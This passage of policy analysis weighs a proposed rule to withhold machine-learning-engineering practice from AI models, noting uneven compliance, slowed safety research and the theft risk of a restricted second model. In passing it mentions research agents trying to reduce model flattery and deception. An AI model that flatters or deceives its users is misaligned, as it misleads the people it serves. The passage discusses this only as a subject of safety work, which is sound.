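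The delay would be useful only if all the leading developers followed the rule and someone used the time to make AI safer. A company that released a restricted model but kept a fully trained one for its own researchers would slow its customers more than itself. Howard made a similar complaint about Fable 5.

The rule would also slow safety research, which uses the same skills. Chen and colleagues' agents trained small models hundreds of times to find ways to reduce flattery and deception. A model without practice at such work might need many more attempts, which academic groups can least afford. Coolblue's demand forecasting and Kenia and colleagues' work on medical scans also need machine learning engineering. Anthropic expected its original restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, while an exclusion rule would make the model worse at machine learning engineering for every user.

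A developer could reduce these drawbacks by training a second version of the model with the missing practice and offering it only to vetted researchers. But the skill would then exist in a set of weights that someone could steal. The researchers' recorded runs would also be well suited to training other models in the same skill.
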